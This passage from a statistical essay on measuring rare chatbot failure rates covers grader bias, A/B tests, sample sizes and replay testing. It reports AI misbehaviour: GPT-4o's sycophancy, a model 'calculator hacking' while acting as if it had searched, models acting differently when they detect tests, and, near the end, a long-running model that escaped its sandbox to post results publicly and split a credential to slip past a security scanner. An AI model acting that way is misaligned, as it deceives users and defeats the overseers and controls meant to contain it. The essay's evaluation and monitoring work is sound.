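Lee and colleagues also give an interval that allows for errors in both samples. In one of their examples, about 200 human checks produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be enough for a benchmark on which a model answers half the questions correctly, but it is far too wide to measure a failure rate of 0.02%.

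Reviewers' mistakes also matter at these rates. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as failures, they add 10 false failures per 100,000 conversations to a true rate of 20 per 100,000. Having a second person review every apparent failure removes many of these mistakes and adds little work, because there are few to review. But a second reviewer cannot settle cases where experts disagree about the definition, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed.

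### When the grader errs differently on the two versions

An intervention can change how a model writes as well as how often it fails. Suppose a retrained chatbot still fails 20 times per 100,000 conversations but now begins harmful replies with an apology. If the apology lowers the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the grader flags 12 real failures and 100 harmless conversations, or 112 in total. A true 25% reduction would produce the same total at the old sensitivity, so a correction that uses the old sensitivity would report a 25% cut even though the failure rate had not changed. A small drop in false positives would cause a similar error. If sensitivity stayed at 80% but false positives fell from 100 to 95 per 100,000, the same correction would report a 31% cut.

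Apologies affect model graders. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two responses was safer, when the only difference was an apology at the start of one. An unbiased grader would call a tie or choose each about equally often. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the response with the apology, while Command R had a net preference of 49% for the one without it. The effect was smaller when the graders compared responses from different models, where the apology shifted GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 percentage points. These are older models making pairwise comparisons, so the numbers may not apply to a current grader that scores one conversation at a time.

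*Know Thy Judge* (2025) found a similar problem in graders that label individual responses. Rewriting responses as stories raised the false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses a grader misses, by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's grader, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgments.

The error can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

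| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw machine grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human checks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divided the grader's bias by a small J. Separate human checks with PPI++ got the direction right, but the estimate was too high. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between them, with intervals, before relying on a shared correction. A gap close to zero is not enough to justify using a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the interval for the gap included zero, yet the shared correction gave a difference of −8.9 points when the true difference was +0.3.

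A developer should therefore draw separate human-checked samples from the group with the intervention and the group without it. Sharing one sample halves the human checking, but it assumes that the grader treats both versions alike, which is the assumption most in doubt when the intervention has changed the style of refusals.

Graders can also be biased by knowing which version produced a conversation or when. In blind grading, the developer removes version names and dates, then shuffles transcripts from both groups and all periods together. A grader who expects the new version to be safer then has less opportunity to give it the benefit of the doubt. Blinding cannot hide a distinctive style, so the developer can ask graders to guess which version wrote each reply. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

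To compare periods, the developer should also regrade archived transcripts from every period with the same grader, keeping its model weights, prompt, rubric and settings fixed. If another company hosts the grader, that company can change it without notice, so the developer should check for changes by rerunning the grader on a fixed set of transcripts. Some results may differ even if the grader hasn't changed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that three of their 11 graders changed 3% to 6% of their results when repeating the same task.

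Regrading makes the standard consistent but not necessarily correct. A frozen grader still misjudges a new refusal style, and it may miss more failures as language changes. *Safety is Contextual* notes that people keep inventing terms to evade moderation, while a trained model does not change. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% over a year, the corrected failure rate would fall by 12.5% even if the system had not improved. New human checks in each period can catch this.

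No grader can score conversations that the developer deleted or never logged, or recover missing context such as images and the results of an agent's tool calls. Regrading also doesn't remove drift.

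## Assigning users at random at the same time

A developer can deal with drift by running an A/B test, which compares a treated group with a control group over the same weeks instead of comparing two periods.

### Why drift cancels

With random assignment, the two groups would have had about the same failure rate if neither had received the intervention. The control group's rate therefore estimates the baseline p0(t), and the treated group's rate estimates p1(t) for the same weeks. Their ratio estimates the effect ratio, with no drift ratio multiplying it.

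In the opening example, the baseline fell by 5% a week, which made a 25% cut look like 39% in a before-and-after comparison. If the developer had instead treated a random half of users for the four weeks after the launch, the control half would have averaged 15.1 failures per 100,000 conversations and the treated half 11.3. The ratio is 0.75, which correctly shows a 25% cut. A jailbreak wave, a vendor's update or a new grader would also cancel out if it changed both groups' rates by the same factor. A fault on only one group's servers would not cancel out, so both versions should run on the same kind of hardware. The share of users in each group should also stay fixed, because otherwise the two averages would weight the weeks differently and drift would bias the comparison again.

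The estimate still applies only to traffic during the test. Suppose again that ordinary requests fail at 10 per 100,000 and sensitive ones at 200, and that an intervention halves failures among sensitive requests only. When 10% of requests are sensitive, it lowers the overall rate from 29 to 19 per 100,000, a 34% cut. If the sensitive share later drops to 5%, the same intervention lowers the rate from 19.5 to 14.5, a 26% cut. The developer can recalculate the effect for a new mix if the logs record the type of request. Users who learn to get around a filter are harder to account for, because a two-week test may end before they learn how.

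### Choosing what to assign

The developer can assign requests, conversations, users or whole organisations. Smaller units give more precise estimates, but they make it more likely that one person uses both versions.

Assigning each request separately mixes the two versions within a conversation. If the old model gives a harmful reply and the new one continues from it, the developer cannot tell which version caused the next failure. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the general rule that the unit of assignment cannot be smaller than the unit of analysis. A developer who counts failures per conversation must therefore assign whole conversations or larger units. Request-level assignment suits services that answer isolated requests. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that web services also often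 use it when they cannot identify users.

Assigning each conversation at random keeps it on one version throughout, but a user who gets a refusal from the new version can open another conversation and get the old one. If the old version then fails, the failure counts against the control group, so the intervention looks better than it would if everyone had it. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, one version's replies can also affect the other's.

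Assigning users avoids most of this and is the usual choice for a chatbot. Its main weakness is that people who have several accounts or use the service signed out can move between groups. If one in ten of each group's conversations reaches the wrong version, a true 25% cut in the failure rate will look like about 20%.

For some business products, the developer must assign whole organisations rather than individual users, because everyone under one contract must have the same features. This leaves far fewer units, and one large customer's unusual month can determine the result. Assigning larger units helps when one user's assignment affects another user's failures, but *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) warns that it can make the confidence intervals very wide.

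### Assigning, checking and comparing

Companies usually assign users with a hash function, which turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The developer joins the user's identifier to a label for the experiment, hashes the result, and takes the remainder after dividing by 100. Users with remainders from 0 to 49 get the intervention and the others don't. Returning users stay in their group without the developer having to store a list of assignments. Each experiment needs its own label, because otherwise the same users would be treated together every time and the effects of one experiment could carry into the next. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) reports that hashing can produce groups of the wrong size.

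The developer should therefore compare the group sizes with the plan before looking at any failures. If the sizes differ from the plan by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a *sample ratio mismatch*. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment, lost logs and data processing errors among the causes, and warns that the resulting selection bias invalidates any conclusion from the experiment.

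Suppose the plan was an even split and the logs show 100,000 control users and 98,600 treated ones. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 600 experiments. The missing 1.4% can bias the result because failures are often concentrated in a few accounts. If a bug in the new version lost the logs of users who had a quarter of that group's failures, an intervention with no effect would appear to cut failures by 25%. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a tool that looks for the cause by checking new and returning users separately and by searching for other experiments that share a hash label.

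The developer then analyses all users in the group they were assigned to, including those who never received the intervention. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose a useless filter times out in long conversations, which make up 10% of conversations but contain 40% of the failures. If the developer drops these conversations from the treated group because the filter did not run, the group's failure rate falls from 20 to 13.3 per 100,000, and the filter appears to cut failures by a third. If the developer keeps them, they correctly find no effect. If the filter works when it runs, the analysis measures its effect with the timeouts included, which is what users would get after a launch.

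Finally, the developer calculates the difference and the ratio between the two groups' failure rates. Suppose each group has 1.1 million conversations, with 220 failures in the control group and 165 in the treated group. The difference is −5 per 100,000 and the ratio is 0.75. If failures are rare and independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the total number of failures, divided by the number of conversations per group, or √385 / 1,100,000, which is about 1.8 per 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −8.5 to −1.5 per 100,000.

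The effect ratio is 165/220, or 0.75. Its 95% interval is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is √(1/165 + 1/220), or 0.103. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.103) gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.92. The intervention probably cut failures, but the reduction could be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

### Sample size for rare failures

The number of conversations needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and the chosen significance level and power. At a 5% significance level, an intervention with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. At 80% power, an intervention with that smallest effect has an 80% chance of producing one.

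With n conversations per group, the standard error of the difference is √((p0 + p1)/n). At the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (p0 + p1) / d²

This is the standard formula for two proportions in Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, simplified for rare events. To detect a fall from 20 to 15 failures per 100,000 conversations, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.00035 / 0.00005², or about 1.1 million conversations per group.

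The control group has to contain about 7.85 × (1 + R) / (1 − R)² failures, where R is the effect ratio, no matter how many conversations it takes to observe them.

| True cut | Failures needed in control group | Conversations per group at 20 per 100,000 | Conversations per group at 2 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 7.5 million | 75 million |
| 25% | 220 | 1.1 million | 11 million |
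| 50% | 47 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |

The chatbot in the running example has 5 million conversations a week. An even split would collect 1.1 million per group in just over three days, although a full week is safer because weekend users may differ from weekday ones. If the developer treats only 1% of traffic, the treated group grows by 50,000 conversations a week. With the other 99% as the control group, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the treated group, and the developer needs 7.85 × (p1 + p0/99) / d², or about 477,000, treated conversations, which takes about nine and a half weeks. If the control group were also limited to 1%, the test would take 22 weeks.

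These figures assume a perfect grader. With the grader described earlier, which has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the flagged rates are 116 and 112 per 100,000, and telling them apart takes about 11 million conversations per group with an even split. If people check every flagged conversation and remove the false positives, the number needed falls to about 1.4 million per group, with roughly 3,100 human checks in total. This works only if the grader misses the same share of failures in both groups.

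### Clustering

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. When the developer assigns users, it isn't true, because some people have many more failures than others. If every unit has m conversations, the variance of the failure rate is larger than for independent conversations by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between units. For rare failures, it is roughly the chance that a conversation fails when another from the same unit has failed, minus the ordinary failure rate. If ρ is 0.05 for users, a user who has had one failure has about a 5% chance of failure in another conversation, compared with 0.02% for users in general.

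| Unit | Conversations per unit | ρ | Design effect | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 | n/a | 1 | 1.1 million |
| User | 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.6 million |
| Organisation | 5,000 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 6.6 million |

Organisations have by far the smallest correlation in the table but the largest design effect, because each contributes so many conversations. The developer would need about 1,300 organisations in each group.

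Ignoring the design effect also makes the result look more certain than it is. In the earlier example, with 220 and 165 failures, a design effect of 1.45 widens the interval for the effect ratio from 0.61–0.92 to 0.59–0.96.

Deng and colleagues consider the simple formula of limited practical value because real users differ greatly in how much they use a chatbot. Suppose 90% of users have 5 conversations each and 10% have 55. The average is still 10, but the heavy users now account for 55% of conversations. If ρ is the same for everyone, m should be the average weighted by each user's number of conversations, which is 32.5, and the design effect is 2.6 rather than 1.45.

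The delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a ratio, handles unequal users without an estimate of ρ. For each user, the developer records the number of conversations N and the number of failures S. With k users in the group and a failure rate of r, the variance of that rate is approximately

variance of (S − r × N) across users / (k × (average N)²)

Economists usually calculate cluster-robust standard errors from a regression instead. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) connects the two approaches, so a developer can use whichever the available software supports.

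Zhou and colleagues use the same variance to plan sample sizes from past traffic. In one of their real experiments, the formula for independent data gave a test length of one week on 10% of daily traffic, while the corrected formula gave four weeks. They also point out that the planned length of the test affects the calculation. A longer test collects more conversations from the same people, so m grows. With a ρ of 0.05, doubling the length of a test so that each user has 20 conversations instead of 10 adds only about 49% more information.

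### Small counts and zero failures

The intervals above rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are only a few failures. Exact tests calculate the probabilities directly. Suppose two equal groups have 9 failures without the intervention and 2 with it. If the intervention did nothing, each of the 11 failures would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of 2 or fewer failures in the treated group would then be (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹, or 3.3%, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 6.5%. The normal approximation gives 3.5%, so the result would be significant at the 5% level under the approximation but not under the exact test.

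If the groups are unequal, the coin is weighted by each group's share of the conversations. In the plan to treat 1% of traffic, an exact test needs about 12 weeks rather than nine and a half for 80% power. Stopping much earlier gives misleading results. After one week, the developer would expect 10 failures in the treated group if the intervention did nothing and 7.5 if it worked. Only 3 or fewer would be significant, and the chance of that is about 6% if the intervention works. A significant result would therefore suggest a cut of at least 70%, when the true cut is 25%. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result also adds false positives.

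Exact tests of this kind also assume that failures are independent. If some users have several failures, the developer can instead count users with at least one failure, or randomly reshuffle the users' group labels thousands of times and see how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the observed one.

If none of the n conversations in the treated group contains a failure, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 3/n for the failure rate. This approximates the rate p at which n conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 50,000 treated conversations without a failure, the limit is 6 per 100,000, well below a baseline of 20 per 100,000. After 10,000, the limit is 30 per 100,000, which is above the baseline, so the intervention may have done nothing. If the grader catches only 80% of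 failures, both limits rise by a quarter.

### Getting by with less data

Some users were already more prone to failures before the test, and by chance one group may contain more of them. The developer can correct for this by replacing each user's result Y with

Y − θ × (X − average X)

where X is the same user's result before the test and θ is the slope from a regression of Y on X. If the correlation between the two is c, this multiplies the variance by 1 − c². The adjustment works well for habits such as time spent on a service, but usually less well for rare failures. For users with 10 conversations before the test and 10 during it, and a ρ of 0.05, the correlation is 0.34 and the variance falls by 12%. With a ρ of 0.005, it falls by only 0.2%. A commoner measure, such as how often the user used to raise sensitive topics, may predict failures better. Whatever the measure, it must come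 from before the assignment, since the intervention could have changed anything later.

Leaving out conversations that the intervention could not have affected often saves more. Suppose the intervention is an extra instruction given to the chatbot only when a classifier detects distress in the user's opening message. The classifier selects 5% of conversations, which contain half of all failures, and the instruction halves the failures among them. The overall rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000, as before, but the rate among the selected conversations falls from 200 to 100. Detecting that drop takes about 23,500 selected conversations per group, which the classifier would select from about 470,000. This test needs less than half as much traffic as one that compares all conversations, and the developer has to grade only about a fiftieth as many conversations.

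For a fair comparison, the classifier also has to run in the control group, where its result is not acted on. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking the group sizes again among the selected users, and keeping selected users in the analysis even if they never received the change. Selecting users by their opening message is safe because they write it before either version has replied. Selecting them by later messages is riskier because the intervention may already have changed the conversation. A retrained model affects every reply, so there are usually no users to leave out.

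The 50% cut applies only to the selected conversations. To get the overall effect, the developer multiplies it by the share of all failures that occur in those conversations, which is also 50%, and gets 25%.

### Milder failures as a proxy

A developer may also count a milder, more common failure instead of the one that matters. If a chatbot gives detailed self-harm instructions in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, detecting a 25% cut in that failure takes 11 million conversations per group. If it is dismissive of a distressed user in 200 of every 100,000, detecting a 25% cut takes only 110,000 per group.

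An intervention can change the two failure rates by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Training a chatbot to be warmer might make dismissive replies rare while making it more willing to go along with a dangerous request. Finding that both failures tend to occur with the same users doesn't rule this out, because the correlation may come from the users' circumstances and not from anything the intervention changes. A well-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack to save lives, but two of the drugs increased deaths.

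A proxy is more credible if past interventions changed its rate and the rate of severe failures by similar factors. Even then, the developer should count the severe failures and report the interval for them, however wide it is. A test with 10 severe failures in each group cannot confirm a 25% cut, but it would probably reveal a fivefold rise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows what can happen when an A/B test measures the wrong outcome. The update was a general improvement to the model, not a safety intervention. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and praised bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt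 late on April 27 and began a full rollback to an earlier version the next day.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. Four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that users preferred the new model's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

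OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, either in the A/B test or in its evaluations before deployment. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. Random assignment worked as intended. There is no sign that drift or a faulty split produced the result, and users probably liked the new version more. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as a measure of whether the model was good for them.

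Training made this proxy even weaker. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

The choice of control also limited what the test could show. After OpenAI withdrew the April version, it returned ChatGPT to a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, which would include the March version. An A/B test against the March version could have shown that the April version was worse, but not whether the March version was acceptable.

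OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to testers' judgement, to improve the A/B tests, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first.

By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests on real traffic, a random sample of responses showed that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The A/B tests compared the models at the same time, so their results are stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison would be. But OpenAI called them preliminary and gave no confidence intervals, sample sizes or underlying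 rates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites outside research that also found later models safer than GPT-4o. This supports the direction of the change but not its size in ordinary traffic. Nobody can now repeat the comparison on ChatGPT's users because OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*).

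### Is it fair to leave a group untreated?

A control group goes without a protection that the developer already has and could give to everyone. If the intervention works, some people in that group will suffer harm that it would have prevented. They are no worse off than all users were the week before, but that is a weak defence because the developer had no protection to offer then.

The better reply is that nobody yet knows whether the intervention protects users. A filter for conversations about suicide might block harmful instructions, but it might also cut off people who were getting useful support. The heart drugs also looked protective at first. Launching such a change for everyone exposes all users to its possible harms and makes those harms harder for the developer to detect.

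The size of the groups affects both risks. In the running example, an even split lasting three days leaves 1.1 million conversations without the intervention, while treating only 1% of traffic for nine and a half weeks leaves 47 million without it. If the intervention works, it would have prevented about 55 failures in the untreated conversations of the even split and about 2,400 in those of the 1% test. If it instead raises the failure rate by 25%, the even split causes about 55 extra failures and the 1% test about 24. A small treated group therefore makes sense when the main worry is that the intervention will do harm, and a short, even split when the main worry is delay.

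The objection should prevail when the intervention will almost certainly help and the failure is grave. If a known prompt reliably extracts instructions for a weapon and a filter blocks it without affecting other requests, the developer should protect everyone at once and estimate the effect some other way. The same applies to repairing an obvious fault. The reply prevails when informed people disagree about whether the intervention helps, or when it has plausible side effects, as most retraining does. It also prevails when the developer can't reach everyone at once, since some users must wait anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose them.

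Even when a test is justified, the control group should keep every protection already known to work, such as crisis hotline messages. The developer should also decide in advance how much harm in either group would end the test. Some users, such as children, may need the new protection from the start, in which case the test's result will not apply to them.

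## Running both versions on the same requests

An A/B test gives the old and new versions to different people, so part of the difference in failure rates depends on who happened to be in each group. A developer can remove this source of chance by running both versions on the same requests.

### Replay and shadow running

In a *replay*, the developer uses a chosen version of the system to generate new responses to logged requests. Each request comes with its *prefix*, the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. In *shadow running*, the new version processes live traffic alongside the old one, and the developer records the new version's output without showing it to anyone or acting on it. Both versions then receive the same mix of requests, so changes in that mix over time cannot cause a difference between them.

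The developer should replay both the old and new versions instead of relying on the old version's logged responses. Suppose web search doesn't work in the replay software, and this prevents half of all failures. The old version failed 200 times in production. The new version, which truly fails 25% less often, fails 75 times in the replay, an apparent cut of 63%. When replayed, the old version fails 100 times, so comparing the two replays gives the correct cut of 25%. This works as long as the missing tool prevents the same share of failures in both versions.

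Shadow running needs less reconstruction because the new version handles each request before the relevant web pages and files change. It suits filters and monitors best, since they only read what the model writes. Anthropic ran a jailbreak filter in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the filter's refusal rate was 0.05%. That figure measures how often the filter would interrupt users, not how many failures it would prevent.

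A shadow run can also expose faults before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker for an agent's output. On its first shadow run, the checker flagged ordinary star ratings as suspicious repetition, a false alarm that would have recurred daily in live use. The fault was fixed the same day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days.

Agents are harder to run in shadow. A second copy of an agent can send real emails or delete real files, so the developer has to block or simulate such actions.

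### A paired test

Suppose the developer replays 1 million requests through both versions. The old version fails on 200 and the new one on 150, including 120 on which both fail.

| | New version fails | New version succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Old version succeeds | 30 | 999,770 | 999,800 |
| Total | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 80 and 30 requests on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally likely to fail, each of these 110 requests would be as likely to count against one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

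z = (80 − 30) / √(80 + 30) = 4.8

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the developer treats the paired results as two independent groups, z is 50 / √350, or 2.7. The estimated difference is 5 failures per 100,000 requests either way, but its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 7.1 with the pairing and from 1.3 to 8.7 without it. Independent groups would need about 3.2 times as many requests per version to reach the same precision as the paired design.

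If the two versions' results differ on only a few requests, the developer can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, does this to compare prompts, and calls an unpaired test on such data invalid and less powerful. As in an A/B test, several differing results from one user are weaker evidence than the same number from different users.

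Pairing helps only if the two versions tend to fail on the same requests. If they never failed together, their results would differ on 350 requests and z would drop back to 2.7. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even the old version would fail on somewhat different requests if it were run twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and finds that in paired comparisons it is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between typical models was 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over several answers per problem. For a developer with plenty of logs, replaying more requests is better than repeating the same ones, because adding requests reduces both kinds of noise. Repetition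 is more useful when requests are scarce, as with records of rare incidents.

An output filter avoids prediction noise because the developer can run it on the old version's stored responses. If it blocks 50 of the 200 failures and wrongly blocked responses don't count as failures, the versions differ on only those 50 requests. The filtered version does better on all of them, so z is 7.1.

### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

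Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results of replay with what later happened in production. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to forecast a new model's failure rates, not estimate the effect of a safety intervention, but the accuracy of replay matters for both.

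The team sampled user messages at random from the previous model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and generated the next response with the new model. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the responses for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, the same graders, using the same instructions, scored the new model's production traffic. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It revised them on April 20, after making the replay more realistic, and first looked at the production results the next day.

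Forecast and actual rates agreed fairly well. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Replay also predicted the direction of change better than Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of past requests that had led to failures. In 13 cases, the production rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the test set did so in 7. Replay got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 responses, but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

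An automated search of replayed responses would also have found a new failure in GPT-5.1 before release. In this failure, called *calculator hacking*, the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Models may behave better in conversations they identify as tests, but they were unlikely to identify replays as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations in traditional evaluations.

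The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
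| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It implied an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's production rate, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how reliable the method is in its current form.

They had also predicted that replay would beat a simple forecast that each failure rate would stay the same as in the previous deployment. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed count was under each forecast, so common failures affect it most. Replay's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds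 of failure whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

Two corrections made after the team had seen the results also weakened the case for replay. In Williams and colleagues' April analysis, replay beat the unchanged-rate forecast on 12 of 20 kinds of failure and had a better average score, though not significantly. But GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, and with the correct rate, the unchanged-rate forecast had the better average. After a separate error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts was fixed, replay beat them on 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, down from 8. The corrected result has a p-value of 0.047, but the paper doesn't treat it as confirmatory because the team made the correction after seeing the results.

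### Telling replay errors from changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from production or because people's requests have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. With the rate from that replay in the middle, the forecast error splits into two factors:

forecast / production rate = [forecast / own-traffic replay] × [own-traffic replay / production rate]

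The first factor compares rates from the same model and replay software on different prefixes, so it measures the error from changed inputs. The second compares rates from the same model on the same kind of traffic, in replay and in production, so it measures the error from the replay environment. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the own-traffic replay gives 8 and the production rate is 16, the factors are 1.25 and 0.5. The errors partly cancel, and the forecast is 0.625 times the true rate.

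For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating responses with different software from the production system, which they have since corrected. Fully separating the sources of error requires traffic from the new model, so it is possible only after release. Before then, a developer can replay the old version on its own traffic and compare the resulting rate with its production rate.

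Drift between the sampling of prefixes and the release adds to the error from changed inputs. Williams and colleagues compared how much failure rates varied within one deployment with how much they changed between adjacent ones. The median variation was larger within a deployment, but above the 75th percentile the changes between deployments were larger. They call the comparison confounded because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so users were not the only source of variation within one. Chance may also have contributed to that variation. If the weekly rates for GPT-5.2 came from the roughly 200,000 conversations that the study lists for it, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times a week.

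Much older inputs can still be useful for ordinary chat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that outside researchers can use without private logs. On average, the predicted failure rates were within a factor of about three of production rates. But WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure associated with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

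### Replaying only the runs that failed

After a serious incident, a developer may want to know whether a new safeguard would have prevented it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a test. During internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods had repeatedly evaded restrictions. Its instructions were to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted them to a public GitHub repository. In another run, it split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

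OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions," and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts and mentions no second replay without the safeguards. It notes in a footnote that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

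That randomness makes the second replay necessary. Suppose a run that failed once fails again 40% of the time. If the developer replays 100 failed runs with no intervention, about 40 will fail, an apparent 60% drop in failures. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because the developer selected only runs that had failed.

| Replay of 100 failed runs | Failures | Change from original runs | Change from replay without safeguard |
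|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 40 | 60% cut | n/a |
| With the safeguard | 30 | 70% cut | 25% cut |

Even with the second replay, 100 runs are too few to confirm this effect. The failure share falls by 10 percentage points, but treating the two replays as independent gives a 95% interval from a 3-point rise to a 23-point fall. Replaying each run ten times under both conditions would narrow the interval to a fall of about 6 to 14 points for these 100 runs.

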